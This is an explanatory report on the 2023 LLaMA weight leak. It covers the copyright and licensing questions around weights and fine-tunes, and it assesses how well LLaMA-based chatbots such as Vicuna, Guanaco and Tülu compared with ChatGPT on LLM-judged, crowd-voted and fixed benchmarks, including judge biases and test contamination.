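If copyright doesn't protect LLaMA's weights, much of this effort was legally unnecessary. Meta claimed copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA in its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which it sent to GitHub that March. The closest precedent in its favour is *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), in which a United States appeals court held that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't readily read it. Like object code, weights are long files of numbers that users copy whole.

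Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, reject the comparison with object code. Object code translates a program that a person wrote, whereas an automatic process set the individual weights after Meta's engineers chose the data and the training method. The US Copyright Office requires a human author to have creative control over a work, and it has refused to register images that people made only by prompting an AI system. Henderson and Lemley think that a developer's control over individual weights is at least as indirect as a prompter's control over an image. They add that weights are functional, and US copyright law excludes procedures and methods of operation.

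Copyright probably does cover Meta's program for running LLaMA. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), that program had a separate licence, GPL v3, which allows redistribution. Meta could not have used that copyright to control the weights anyway, because llama.cpp ran them without Meta's code.

Meta could also argue that the weights are a protected compilation of its training text. But it did not own most of that text, and filtering web pages automatically may not be creative enough to qualify for protection. The argument would also help authors who claim that models contain their books. Some of them sued Meta, arguing that LLaMA was a derivative work of their books. Foley & Lardner's *Use of Personal Information in Training AI Models Should be the Same* recounts that the court sided with Meta on its motion to dismiss.

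The answer might be different under European law, because the EU has a separate right that protects investment in a database, even an uncreative one. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, examined whether this right could apply to weights. One difficulty is that the law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

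### Is a delta a derivative work?

If copyright protects the weights, Meta could argue that a delta is a derivative work because every number in it depends on LLaMA and its only practical use is to make a modified copy. The developer could reply that the file contains none of Meta's weights and that nobody can recover LLaMA from the delta alone. American courts generally require a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original, and a list of small differences looks nothing like the weights.

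That reply is fairly good for the delta and better for an adapter, but it fails for a merged copy, which is plainly similar to the original. Even for the delta, it doesn't cover the developer copying and modifying LLaMA to produce it, or the user making another modified copy by applying it. Both steps would still need Meta's permission, which the licence gave for non-commercial research.

### Does the licence bind people who took the torrent?

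The licence counts use of the software as acceptance, so Meta could argue that anyone who ran LLaMA had agreed to the terms. But a contract binds only its parties. California law governs the licence, and the federal appeals court that covers California enforces terms that users click to accept, but not terms that are merely posted on a website. Someone who got the files from a torrent did not click to accept the terms and may never have seen them.

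Escaping the contract would not help that person if the weights have copyright protection, because copying them without a licence would then be infringement. The answer therefore depends on both questions:

| | Copyright protects the weights | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant who breaks the terms | Meta could sue for infringement and probably for breach of contract | Meta could sue only for breach of contract, and might lose |
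| Person who took the torrent | Meta could sue for infringement | Meta probably has no good claim |

Meta might lose the contract case because federal copyright law can override a contract that gives a company something like a copyright of its own. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. Henderson and Lemley expect some courts to uphold a ban on commercial use because it resembles a demand that commercial users pay.

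### What OpenAI's terms added

Taori and colleagues' second legal reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research was that OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. LMSYS made Vicuna's demo subject to OpenAI's terms, LLaMA's licence and ShareGPT's privacy practices. OpenAI's restriction came with the training data, so a developer could not avoid it by switching to another base model.

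ChatGPT's answers were easy to overlook in a mixed dataset. OpenAssistant's LLaMA model was trained on them as well as on volunteers' messages. The settings published with its XOR files list 80% of a Vicuna dataset, which contained ChatGPT's answers.

Stanford had bought Alpaca's training data from OpenAI, so it had presumably accepted OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could have argued that Alpaca competed with its products, although a free research model offered little competition. LMSYS was in a better position, at least for Vicuna's data, because ShareGPT's users had obtained the answers, not LMSYS itself. OpenAI might have had a claim against those users, but its terms did not automatically bind everyone who later read or copied their posts.

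Copyright would probably not fill the gap, because a machine wrote the answers and OpenAI's later terms assign whatever rights it has in them to the user. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on competition even harder to enforce than other restrictions. They cite a case in which the lyrics website Genius tried to use its terms to stop Google from copying lyrics from the site. Genius did not own the lyrics, and an appeals court ruled in 2022 that copyright law overrode its contract claim.

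The issue returned in early 2025, when OpenAI and others accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. In their article that March, Henderson and Lemley wrote that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* still calls copyright in weights an open question. The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights* observes that control over copying has fallen to companies' terms of service almost by accident, but Henderson and Lemley think courts may refuse to enforce that kind of contract.

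## Whether the chatbots matched ChatGPT

OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to build competitors mattered only if the LLaMA-based chatbots were good enough to compete. In spring 2023, several developers reported results close to those of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 graded the answers behind the best-known figures, 92% of ChatGPT's score for Vicuna and 99.3% for Guanaco. Harder questions and public votes later showed a wider gap, although people comparing two answers often preferred the LLaMA-based one.

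### The claims

Taori and colleagues at Stanford compared Alpaca 7B with text-davinci-003, an older model than ChatGPT that had generated Alpaca's fine-tuning data. The test used everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. The five student authors read pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With only 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could have been anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The team acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

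LMSYS tested Vicuna on 80 questions selected from a set GPT-4 had generated, ten in each of eight categories such as role-play, coding and rough estimation. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer alongside another chatbot's and scored each out of 10. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. LMSYS put "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of its announcement, and the asterisk led to a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

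GPT-4 scored weak answers generously. Untuned LLaMA 13B often fails to answer a question at all, yet it got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. Since Vicuna got 92% of ChatGPT's score, this puts LLaMA at about 68% of it, so Vicuna closed three quarters of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. GPT-4 was also evidently grading partly by comparison, because Vicuna's total changed from 704 beside Alpaca to 638 beside ChatGPT, although its answers were the same.

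Dettmers and colleagues reused the 80 questions to test Guanaco and ran each comparison in both orders. Guanaco 65B got 96.7% of ChatGPT's score when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9% when Guanaco's came first, for an average of 99.3% with a margin of error of 4.4 points. They wrote that this essentially closed the gap on this benchmark, but warned that chatbot benchmarks of the time were "not trustworthy" for accurately measuring performance. On a larger set of 953 messages from OpenAssistant's data, the 65B model was still about level with ChatGPT. Guanaco 13B's expected share of wins against ChatGPT, calculated from the published ratings, fell from 42% on the 80 questions to 32% on the larger set.

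### "We Have No Moat"

The boldest version of the claim appeared in a leaked memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the memo had circulated within Google in early April. The leaked version includes a timeline that runs to 15 April, so somebody probably updated the memo after it first circulated.

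Sernau argued that Google and OpenAI had no lasting advantage, or moat, over people working with open models. A LoRA fine-tune cost about $100 and took less than a day, and developers could stack one improvement on another. He expected these small gains to accumulate until they outweighed the disadvantage of a smaller base model. He wrote that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and that few customers would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models itself.

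In his memo, Sernau cited tests with people as evidence. In Koala's test, users preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, and OpenAssistant's model won 48.3% of comparisons with ChatGPT. Sernau called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect" but still thought the model was clearly better than earlier ones. Patel and Ahmad noted that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

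His argument holds only if the tests measured what customers would pay for and repeated fine-tuning can make up for a weaker base model.

### How an LLM judge works and where it goes wrong

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included Vicuna's developers, was the fullest early study of LLM judges. It described three ways to use one. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a question, two answers, and instructions to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, explain the judgment briefly, and then choose one answer or declare a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score from 1 to 10. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models, since ten models make 45 pairs but need only ten grades per question. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains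 a correct solution.

In the pairwise prompt, the researchers instructed the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. To test whether GPT-4 ignored the order, they had it judge pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, in both orders. It gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude was consistent in only 24%. Order mattered most when the two models were closely matched. GPT-4 was almost always consistent when comparing GPT-3.5 with untuned LLaMA, but its verdict changed with the order about a quarter of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with Vicuna. One remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

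To test for a preference for long answers, the team took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 21 times out of 23, while GPT-4 did so only twice. But that kind of padding is easy to spot. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalyzes votes from the same study, reports that longer answers won far more often with both human and LLM judges. Some of those wins may be deserved, because better models often give fuller answers. Alpaca, whose training data had a 100-word limit, was at a disadvantage either way.

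A judge may also favour its own style. GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure of the cause. On Vicuna's questions, the ratings from Dettmers and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 71% chance of beating Guanaco 65B when people voted and an 87% chance when GPT-4 did. Such a bias would have made Guanaco look worse against GPT-4. It could have helped Vicuna against models trained on answers written by people, because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, whose style is probably close to GPT-4's. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a judge from a different model family and warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

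A more basic weakness was that GPT-4 could accept wrong answers to mathematics questions it was able to solve. In one question, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct. When asked the question by itself, it got $280. In 20 judgments on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. It did so six times when told to solve the problem first, and three times when shown a solution it had written separately. Vicuna's original test included mathematics and coding questions, and LMSYS had noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging them.

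Despite these faults, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. When both GPT-4 and a person chose a winner, they chose the same one 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement was around 70% for models of similar quality and nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GPT-4 was therefore reliable for showing that Vicuna was more useful than untuned LLaMA, but much less so for deciding whether Guanaco had caught up with ChatGPT.

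Model judges have improved since 2023, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found that newer judges that also process images were influenced by the order and length of answers and favoured their own.

### What crowd workers missed

An LLM judge that agrees with people will also repeat their mistakes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues examined how serious those mistakes were. They trained imitation models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, along with a research collection of ChatGPT's answers and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

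The researchers then had 71 crowd workers compare pairs of answers to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model. Three workers rated each pair, and by majority vote, about 70% of the best imitation model's answers were equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the answers, and its ratings showed the same trends.

"Equal or better" is a lenient measure. If a model won 25% of comparisons, tied 45% and lost 30%, it would score 70% while losing more often than it won. Gudibande and colleagues also removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. This made the ratings more trustworthy but excluded coding, at which the models were weak.

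The models imitated ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT on a second try 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for untuned LLaMA to 98% for that imitation. The imitations also wrote less toxic text, because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did.

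Their scores on fixed tests such as MMLU did not improve in the same way. On NaturalQuestions, LLaMA 13B fell from 20% to 15% after training on the general conversations but rose to 27% after training on synthetic questions modelled on that test. ChatGPT scored 31%. A larger base model had helped more than extra conversations, so the researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. This contradicts Sernau's view that small fine-tunes would make up for a weaker base model.

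Human ratings of Guanaco fit the same pattern. Crowd workers rated Guanaco 7B as highly as the 33B version and well above ChatGPT on Vicuna's questions. It is much more likely that they couldn't see differences in knowledge than that a 7B model matched the other two.

The finding that imitation adds no knowledge is less secure. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 370 million tokens of ShareGPT conversations, and its MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 47.1. The 13B model's score rose from 47.0 to 52.1. They made three passes through their data, while Gudibande and colleagues made one pass through a smaller set. The reported learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was also 100 times as high in the *False Promise* study. If that figure is not a misprint, the large adjustments may have damaged knowledge that smaller ones would have preserved. Gudibande and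 colleagues noted that reinforcement learning or better-chosen data might give better results. Their finding that raters can miss large differences in accuracy is stronger because it does not depend on how well the models were trained.

### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a harder test than Vicuna's original 80 questions. It also has 80 questions, but people wrote them, and each has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a version in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each of a chatbot's 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the chatbot's result is the average.

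The table lists the models in order of release. The scores come from Zheng and colleagues and from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). The last column is calculated from these scores.

| Model | Released | MT-Bench | Share of GPT-3.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | February 2023 | 2.61 | 33% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 7.94 | 100% |
| Alpaca 13B | March 2023 | 4.53 | 57% |
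| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8.99 | 113% |
| Vicuna 13B | March 2023 | 6.39 | 80% |
| Guanaco 33B | May 2023 | 6.53 | 82% |
| Guanaco 65B | May 2023 | 6.41 | 81% |
| WizardLM 30B | By June 2023 | 7.01 | 88% |
| Vicuna 33B | June 2023 | 7.12 | 90% |

Vicuna 13B fell from 92% of ChatGPT's score to 80%, even though the version in this table had trained on 125,000 conversations instead of 70,000. Guanaco 65B fell from 99% to 81%. LLaMA fell much further, from about 68% to 33%, so the harder test also shows how much the tuning had helped. A percentage of ChatGPT's score is hard to interpret without the untuned model's score. On the harder test, Vicuna covered 71% of the distance between LLaMA 13B and GPT-3.5, close to the three quarters it covered in the original test.

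Differences of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench probably mean nothing, since Guanaco 65B scored below the 33B version. At 13B, WizardLM's first version scored 6.35, almost the same as Vicuna, according to a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face (2023). It therefore showed none of the advantage over Vicuna that WizardLM's developers had found with their own questions. Version 1.1 scored 6.76.

### Chatbot Arena

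LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, on 24 April 2023. A visitor asks any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Because visitors bring their own questions, developers can't prepare for a fixed list.

The site turned votes into Elo ratings. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half, is

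1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of their matchups, and models with equal ratings are each expected to win 50%. After each vote, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. Only differences between ratings have meaning. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), Vicuna 13B led in the first week with a rating of 1169, but OpenAI's models were not yet included. A week later they were, and Vicuna's rating was 1083.

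The last two columns are calculated from the ratings.

| Votes up to | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-based model | Expected share against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2023 | 1274 | 1155 | Vicuna 13B, 1083 | 40% | 25% |
| 22 May | 1225 | 1143 | Vicuna 13B, 1054 | 37% | 27% |
| 19 June | 1227 | 1130 | Vicuna 13B, 1061 | 40% | 28% |
| About 2 August | 1206 | 1122 | Vicuna 33B, 1096 | 46% | 35% |

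The May ratings are from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) and *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023). The June ratings are from LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)*, and the August ratings are from a leaderboard file on Hugging Face. Guanaco 33B was rated 1065 in June, which gives it an expected score of 41% against GPT-3.5. Readers of later tables need to check model versions because by September the "Vicuna-13B" in the Hugging Face file was version 1.5, which LMSYS had built on Llama 2.

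Five months after the leak, Vicuna 33B was close to GPT-3.5 in the votes of people who chose their own questions. These votes are better evidence of near-parity than any of the original percentages because they come from many independent users. But like the crowd workers, voters who didn't know a subject could judge whether an answer was clear, though often not whether it was right.

### What a user gained

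Vicuna's strengths varied by task. Zheng and colleagues calculated each model's average win rate against the others on MT-Bench. Ties counted for neither side.

| Category | LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 10.1 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Science and technology | 6.8 | 47.0 | 52.8 |
| Writing | 15.1 | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Role-play | 15.1 | 39.2 | 60.6 |
| Coding | 2.1 | 36.9 | 55.0 |
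| Extracting information | 9.3 | 29.2 | 48.8 |
| Reasoning | 7.8 | 20.1 | 32.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.5 | 18.0 | 63.8 |

Vicuna was a reasonable substitute for GPT-3.5 for explaining a general topic or drafting a text, and it could run privately on the user's own computer. The gap was largest in mathematics, where a user would have noticed it quickly.

Models with nearly equal chat scores could also differ in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna 7B on 3,000 selected conversations and another on the whole dataset, which had 77 times as much text. GPT-4 gave the first version 5.95 on MT-Bench and the second 6.00, both more than twice untuned LLaMA's 2.74. On MMLU, however, the first scored 37.3, only two points above LLaMA, and the second scored 47.1.

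The missing knowledge led to confident mistakes. Guanaco correctly named Lusaka as the capital of Zambia, but when Dettmers and colleagues asked when the singer who popularized "I'll Keep the Lovelight Burning" was born, it named Al Jolson and gave his birth year as 1886. Jolson was born that year, but a different singer popularized the song.

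## How far scores on fixed tests rose, and how quickly

A test with fixed answers reveals mistakes that a voter may miss, such as a wrong birth year. It can also show how much a developer's training improved LLaMA, but only if the tests before and after training were the same, and in 2023 they often differed.

### What a fair comparison requires

The tuned model and its base must be the same size. The tester must give both the same prompts, with the same number of solved examples, and score them with the same program. The tuned model must not have trained on the test questions.

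The scoring program matters more than one might expect. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs on the same MMLU questions, each with five solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Original program | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's early version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
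| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |

The original MMLU program, from the test's developers, compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and takes the most probable as the model's answer. HELM has the model write its answer, so the model gets no credit if some other word is more probable than all four letters. EleutherAI's early version compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. A developer who tested the unmodified 65B LLaMA with the original program and subtracted EleutherAI's figure for the same model could report a gain of 15 points.

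Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested every submitted model in the same way, first used EleutherAI's early version of the MMLU test program. That version put Falcon 40B four points above LLaMA 65B, while the original program puts LLaMA eight points ahead. Hugging Face later switched to a corrected version and replaced the scores. Rankings from before the change cannot be compared with later ones, so the leaderboard has no consistent month-by-month record of the best LLaMA 1 models from the beginning.

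Even with the corrected program, testers could get different results. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread about the leaderboard, one user reported 63.7 for LLaMA 65B and 66.8 for Guanaco 65B, a gain of 3.1 points. Guanaco's developers had measured 62.2 for Guanaco, about a point below their score for LLaMA. The user's figure is unconfirmed, but the two testers disagreed about the gain even though their LLaMA scores were almost the same.

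### Twelve datasets and one set of tests

In June 2023, Wang, Ivison and colleagues published the fullest controlled comparison, *How Far Can Camels Go?* They tuned LLaMA on twelve public datasets, including those from Alpaca, Baize, OpenAssistant and Wang's earlier Self-Instruct project. They put all the examples into one chat format, made two passes through each dataset and adjusted all the model's weights.

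The team first trained separate 7B and 13B models on each dataset. It then combined seven of the datasets into a mixture of about 490,000 examples and trained all four sizes of LLaMA on it, producing the Tülu models. The mixture contained FLAN v2 tasks, worked solutions to reasoning problems, answers written by people, and text from OpenAI's models.

All the models took the same tests. The prompts included no solved examples for MMLU, eight for GSM8K and three for BIG-Bench Hard. TyDi QA consists of questions about passages in 11 languages. A HumanEval problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts passed. The table also shows how much of the gap between LLaMA's score and ChatGPT's was closed by tuning, calculated as Tülu's gain over LLaMA divided by that gap.

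| Test | LLaMA 7B | Tülu 7B | Gap closed | LLaMA 65B | Tülu 65B | Gap closed | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.5 | 44.8 | 37% | 58.7 | 59.2 | 5% | 67.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.0 | 25.0 | 23% | 50.0 | 59.0 | 35% | 76.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 33.0 | 38.5 | 17% | 58.1 | 54.4 | Gap grew | 66.1 |
| HumanEval | 20.5 | 29.1 | 13% | 46.9 | 49.4 | 6% | 88.4 |
| TyDi QA | 38.4 | 43.5 | 38% | 56.8 | 56.6 | Already ahead | 51.9 |

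Tuning improved the 7B model on every test but clearly improved the 65B model only in mathematics. The evidence for that gain is limited because Wang and colleagues used only 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to save time, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. They also couldn't rule out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on some of the test questions, in which case ChatGPT's real lead was smaller.

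### Why smaller models gained more

The team concluded that tuning does little for abilities that are already strong in the base model. Its MMLU results with and without solved examples support this:

| MMLU | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no examples | 31.5 | 42.3 | 54.6 | 58.7 |
| Tülu, no examples | 44.8 | 49.3 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Gain | 13.3 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA, five examples | 33.8 | 46.4 | 57.9 | 63.3 |
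| Tülu, five examples | 47.1 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| Gain | 13.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Putting five examples in the prompt helped the 30B model about as much as tuning did. The examples helped the 65B model more than tuning did, and the tuned version scored lower than the base model when both had examples. The 7B model gained little from the examples and more from tuning.

The improvement need not have come from new knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argued in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that MMLU partly measures skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Small models, for instance, tend to favour answer A whatever the question, so a 7B model can gain points by learning how such tests work. FLAN v2 resembles MMLU, and training on it alone brought LLaMA 7B to 45.4, slightly above Tülu. If the other 390,000 examples in Tülu's training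 mixture had taught the model many new facts, Tülu should have scored higher.

The pattern was less regular in mathematics. On GSM8K, the 13B model gained most, rising from 14.5 to 40.5, and the 30B model rose from 36 to 53. The 7B model gained less, probably because it made too many mistakes in the intermediate steps.

### Datasets that harmed skills

Training on some datasets made LLaMA worse. The results below are for the 13B model, and the last column gives the percentage of its answers that GPT-4 rated above those of text-davinci-003.

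| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA | HumanEval | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| SuperNI (older language tasks) | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| FLAN v2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Worked solutions | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
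| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca's requests, GPT-4's answers | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT conversations | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Tülu mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Self-Instruct's examples lowered every score. Untuned GPT-3 had written them, and many of its answers were wrong.

Training on SuperNI raised the MMLU score by seven points but cut BIG-Bench Hard from 39.3 to 4.5. Results for the 7B model suggest that the training left most of its ability to solve the problems intact. It scored 37.4 on BIG-Bench Hard when the prompt asked for an immediate answer, better than untuned LLaMA's 32.2, but 3.3 when the prompt asked it to reason first. SuperNI's answers average only 39 tokens, so the model had probably learned to reply briefly and no longer wrote out the steps. It may also have left out the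 phrase "So the answer is", which the scoring program used to find the answer.

Training on chat data lowered scores most on TyDi QA. Wang and colleagues attributed the drop to forgetting, because these datasets contain little text in languages other than English. The scoring may also have contributed, since it measures overlap with a short reference answer, so a long reply can lose points even when correct.

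The choice of training data had an even larger effect on a test of hateful language. When the team gave LLaMA 13B prompts designed to draw out abuse of particular groups, it produced toxic text 82.6% of the time. The rate was 0.1% for Tülu 13B and 92.0% for a version trained on programming exercises. Meta had published toxicity scores only for untuned models, so no one could have predicted either result from them.

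### GPT-4's preferences

The last column of the table above gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with one from text-davinci-003 and chose the better one. The win rates had little relation to the other scores. The model trained on FLAN v2 had the highest MMLU score in the table but the lowest win rate.

Win rates rose with the variety of words in the answers, which usually increases with length. Across the 13B models, the correlation between a model's win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in its answers was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The team also built a dummy judge that always picked the answer with more distinct tokens. Its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in the win rates from GPT-4's judgments.

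Some of the fuller answers may have deserved to win. But a 13B model trained on ShareGPT conversations won 70.5% of its comparisons, while Tülu 65B, which solved more than twice as many GSM8K problems, won 61.8%. GPT-4 also gave Tülu 7B a higher win rate than a 65B model trained only on the human-written datasets, though human experts found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

Alpaca 7B's result shows how much the choice of judge and questions can affect a score. Its developers judged the answers to everyday requests themselves and reported a near-tie with text-davinci-003. Wang's team trained a 7B model on the same data, and it won only 21.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, in which GPT-4 judged answers to a wider range of requests.

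Alpaca probably lost many of GPT-4's votes because its answers were short. The team also trained a 7B model on Alpaca's requests with new answers from GPT-4, which averaged 162 tokens instead of 65. This raised the win rate from 21.4% to 57.3%, but the MMLU score only from 41.6 to 42.2. GPT-4's answers were no doubt better as well as longer, but training on them hardly improved the model's knowledge, at least as measured by MMLU.

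### Meta's own tuned model

LLaMA-I, the instruction-tuned 65B model in Meta's paper, scored 68.9 on MMLU when given five solved examples. Tülu 65B scored 60.8 with five examples, 8.1 points lower. Tülu scored 59.2 without examples, so comparing that score with LLaMA-I's overstates the difference at 9.7 points. The two teams' tests were probably very similar, because their five-example scores for untuned LLaMA 65B were nearly identical, at 63.4 and 63.3.

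Most of the remaining difference must therefore come from the training. Meta followed Google's instruction-tuning method closely, while FLAN v2 made up only about a fifth of Tülu's examples, alongside conversations and code. Tülu was a more general assistant, but it scored lower on MMLU than Meta's earlier LLaMA-I, as did Guanaco 65B, even by the higher of its two scores. By their developers' measurements, both models scored closer to untuned LLaMA 65B than to LLaMA-I, so the base model's score was a better predictor of their MMLU results.

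### Practice and contamination

Contamination means a model has trained on the test questions themselves, so its score partly measures memory. Training on similar questions is legitimate, but it also makes a gain on one test a poor guide to wider ability.

Much of Tülu's improvement in mathematics came from practice on questions of the same kind as those in the test. The worked solutions in its training mixture include GSM8K's training questions, which are separate from the test questions (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Camels in a Changing Climate*). Training on the worked solutions alone brought LLaMA 13B to 40.0, almost Tülu's score. Training on ShareGPT conversations instead brought it to 27.0, which suggests that about half of the gain did not depend on practice with GSM8K. At 65B, the ShareGPT model scored 59.0, the same as Tülu, while at 7B it scored 9.5, no better than untuned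 LLaMA.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite a study by Li and Flanigan (2024) that found small amounts of benchmark-specific data in the training sets of both Alpaca and Vicuna. Such small amounts can't explain gains across many subjects, but they are a reason to distrust score differences of a point or two.

Contamination became a bigger concern with later models. Ivison's team dropped TruthfulQA from some of its comparisons after finding that a popular training dataset used the test's prompts. In 2024, Hugging Face replaced its first leaderboard, partly because some newer models showed signs of contamination and partly because models had reached human-level scores on several of the leaderboard's tests, according to its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

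Since nobody can reliably detect or prevent practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed giving every model the same amount of it before testing. They tried this on 56 base models, including all four sizes of LLaMA 1, and compared models trained before and after November 2023. To allow for differences in computation, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

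A is the model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and r is the score from guessing. Below a threshold, c, models do no better than guessing. Above it, α sets how fast accuracy rises with computation. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average advantage in accuracy over older ones trained with the same computation.

Before fine-tuning, the newer models led the older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, or about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models had no statistically significant advantage on either test. The older models had improved much more, and some that had scored no better than guessing gained at least 10 points. Three passes through the multiple-choice questions came to about 90 million tokens,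 or 0.009% of the tokens used in LLaMA 7B's original training.

In a second experiment, the researchers tuned only the older models and compared them with untuned copies. The average gains were slightly larger than the 7 and 19 points that had separated newer models from older ones. These averages include other model families, so they don't give LLaMA's own gain, but they show that base scores from early 2023 underestimated what models of that generation could do after a cheap, specialized fine-tune. A developer with suitable training data can run the same check before releasing a model.

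### The gains by date

The next table lists dates by time since the leak on 3 March 2023. For each date, it gives the largest gains in the Tülu study from the kinds of data used in LLaMA fine-tunes released by then. The MMLU scores are from prompts with no solved examples, and the GSM8K scores are from prompts with eight.

| Time after the leak | Training data | Size and test | Before | After | Gain |
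|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | No tuned model yet released | – | – | – | – |
| One month | ShareGPT conversations | 7B, MMLU | 31.5 | 44.5 | 13.0 |
| One month | ShareGPT conversations | 13B, GSM8K | 14.5 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| Three months | Human-written datasets, including FLAN v2 | 7B, MMLU | 31.5 | 46.2 | 14.7 |
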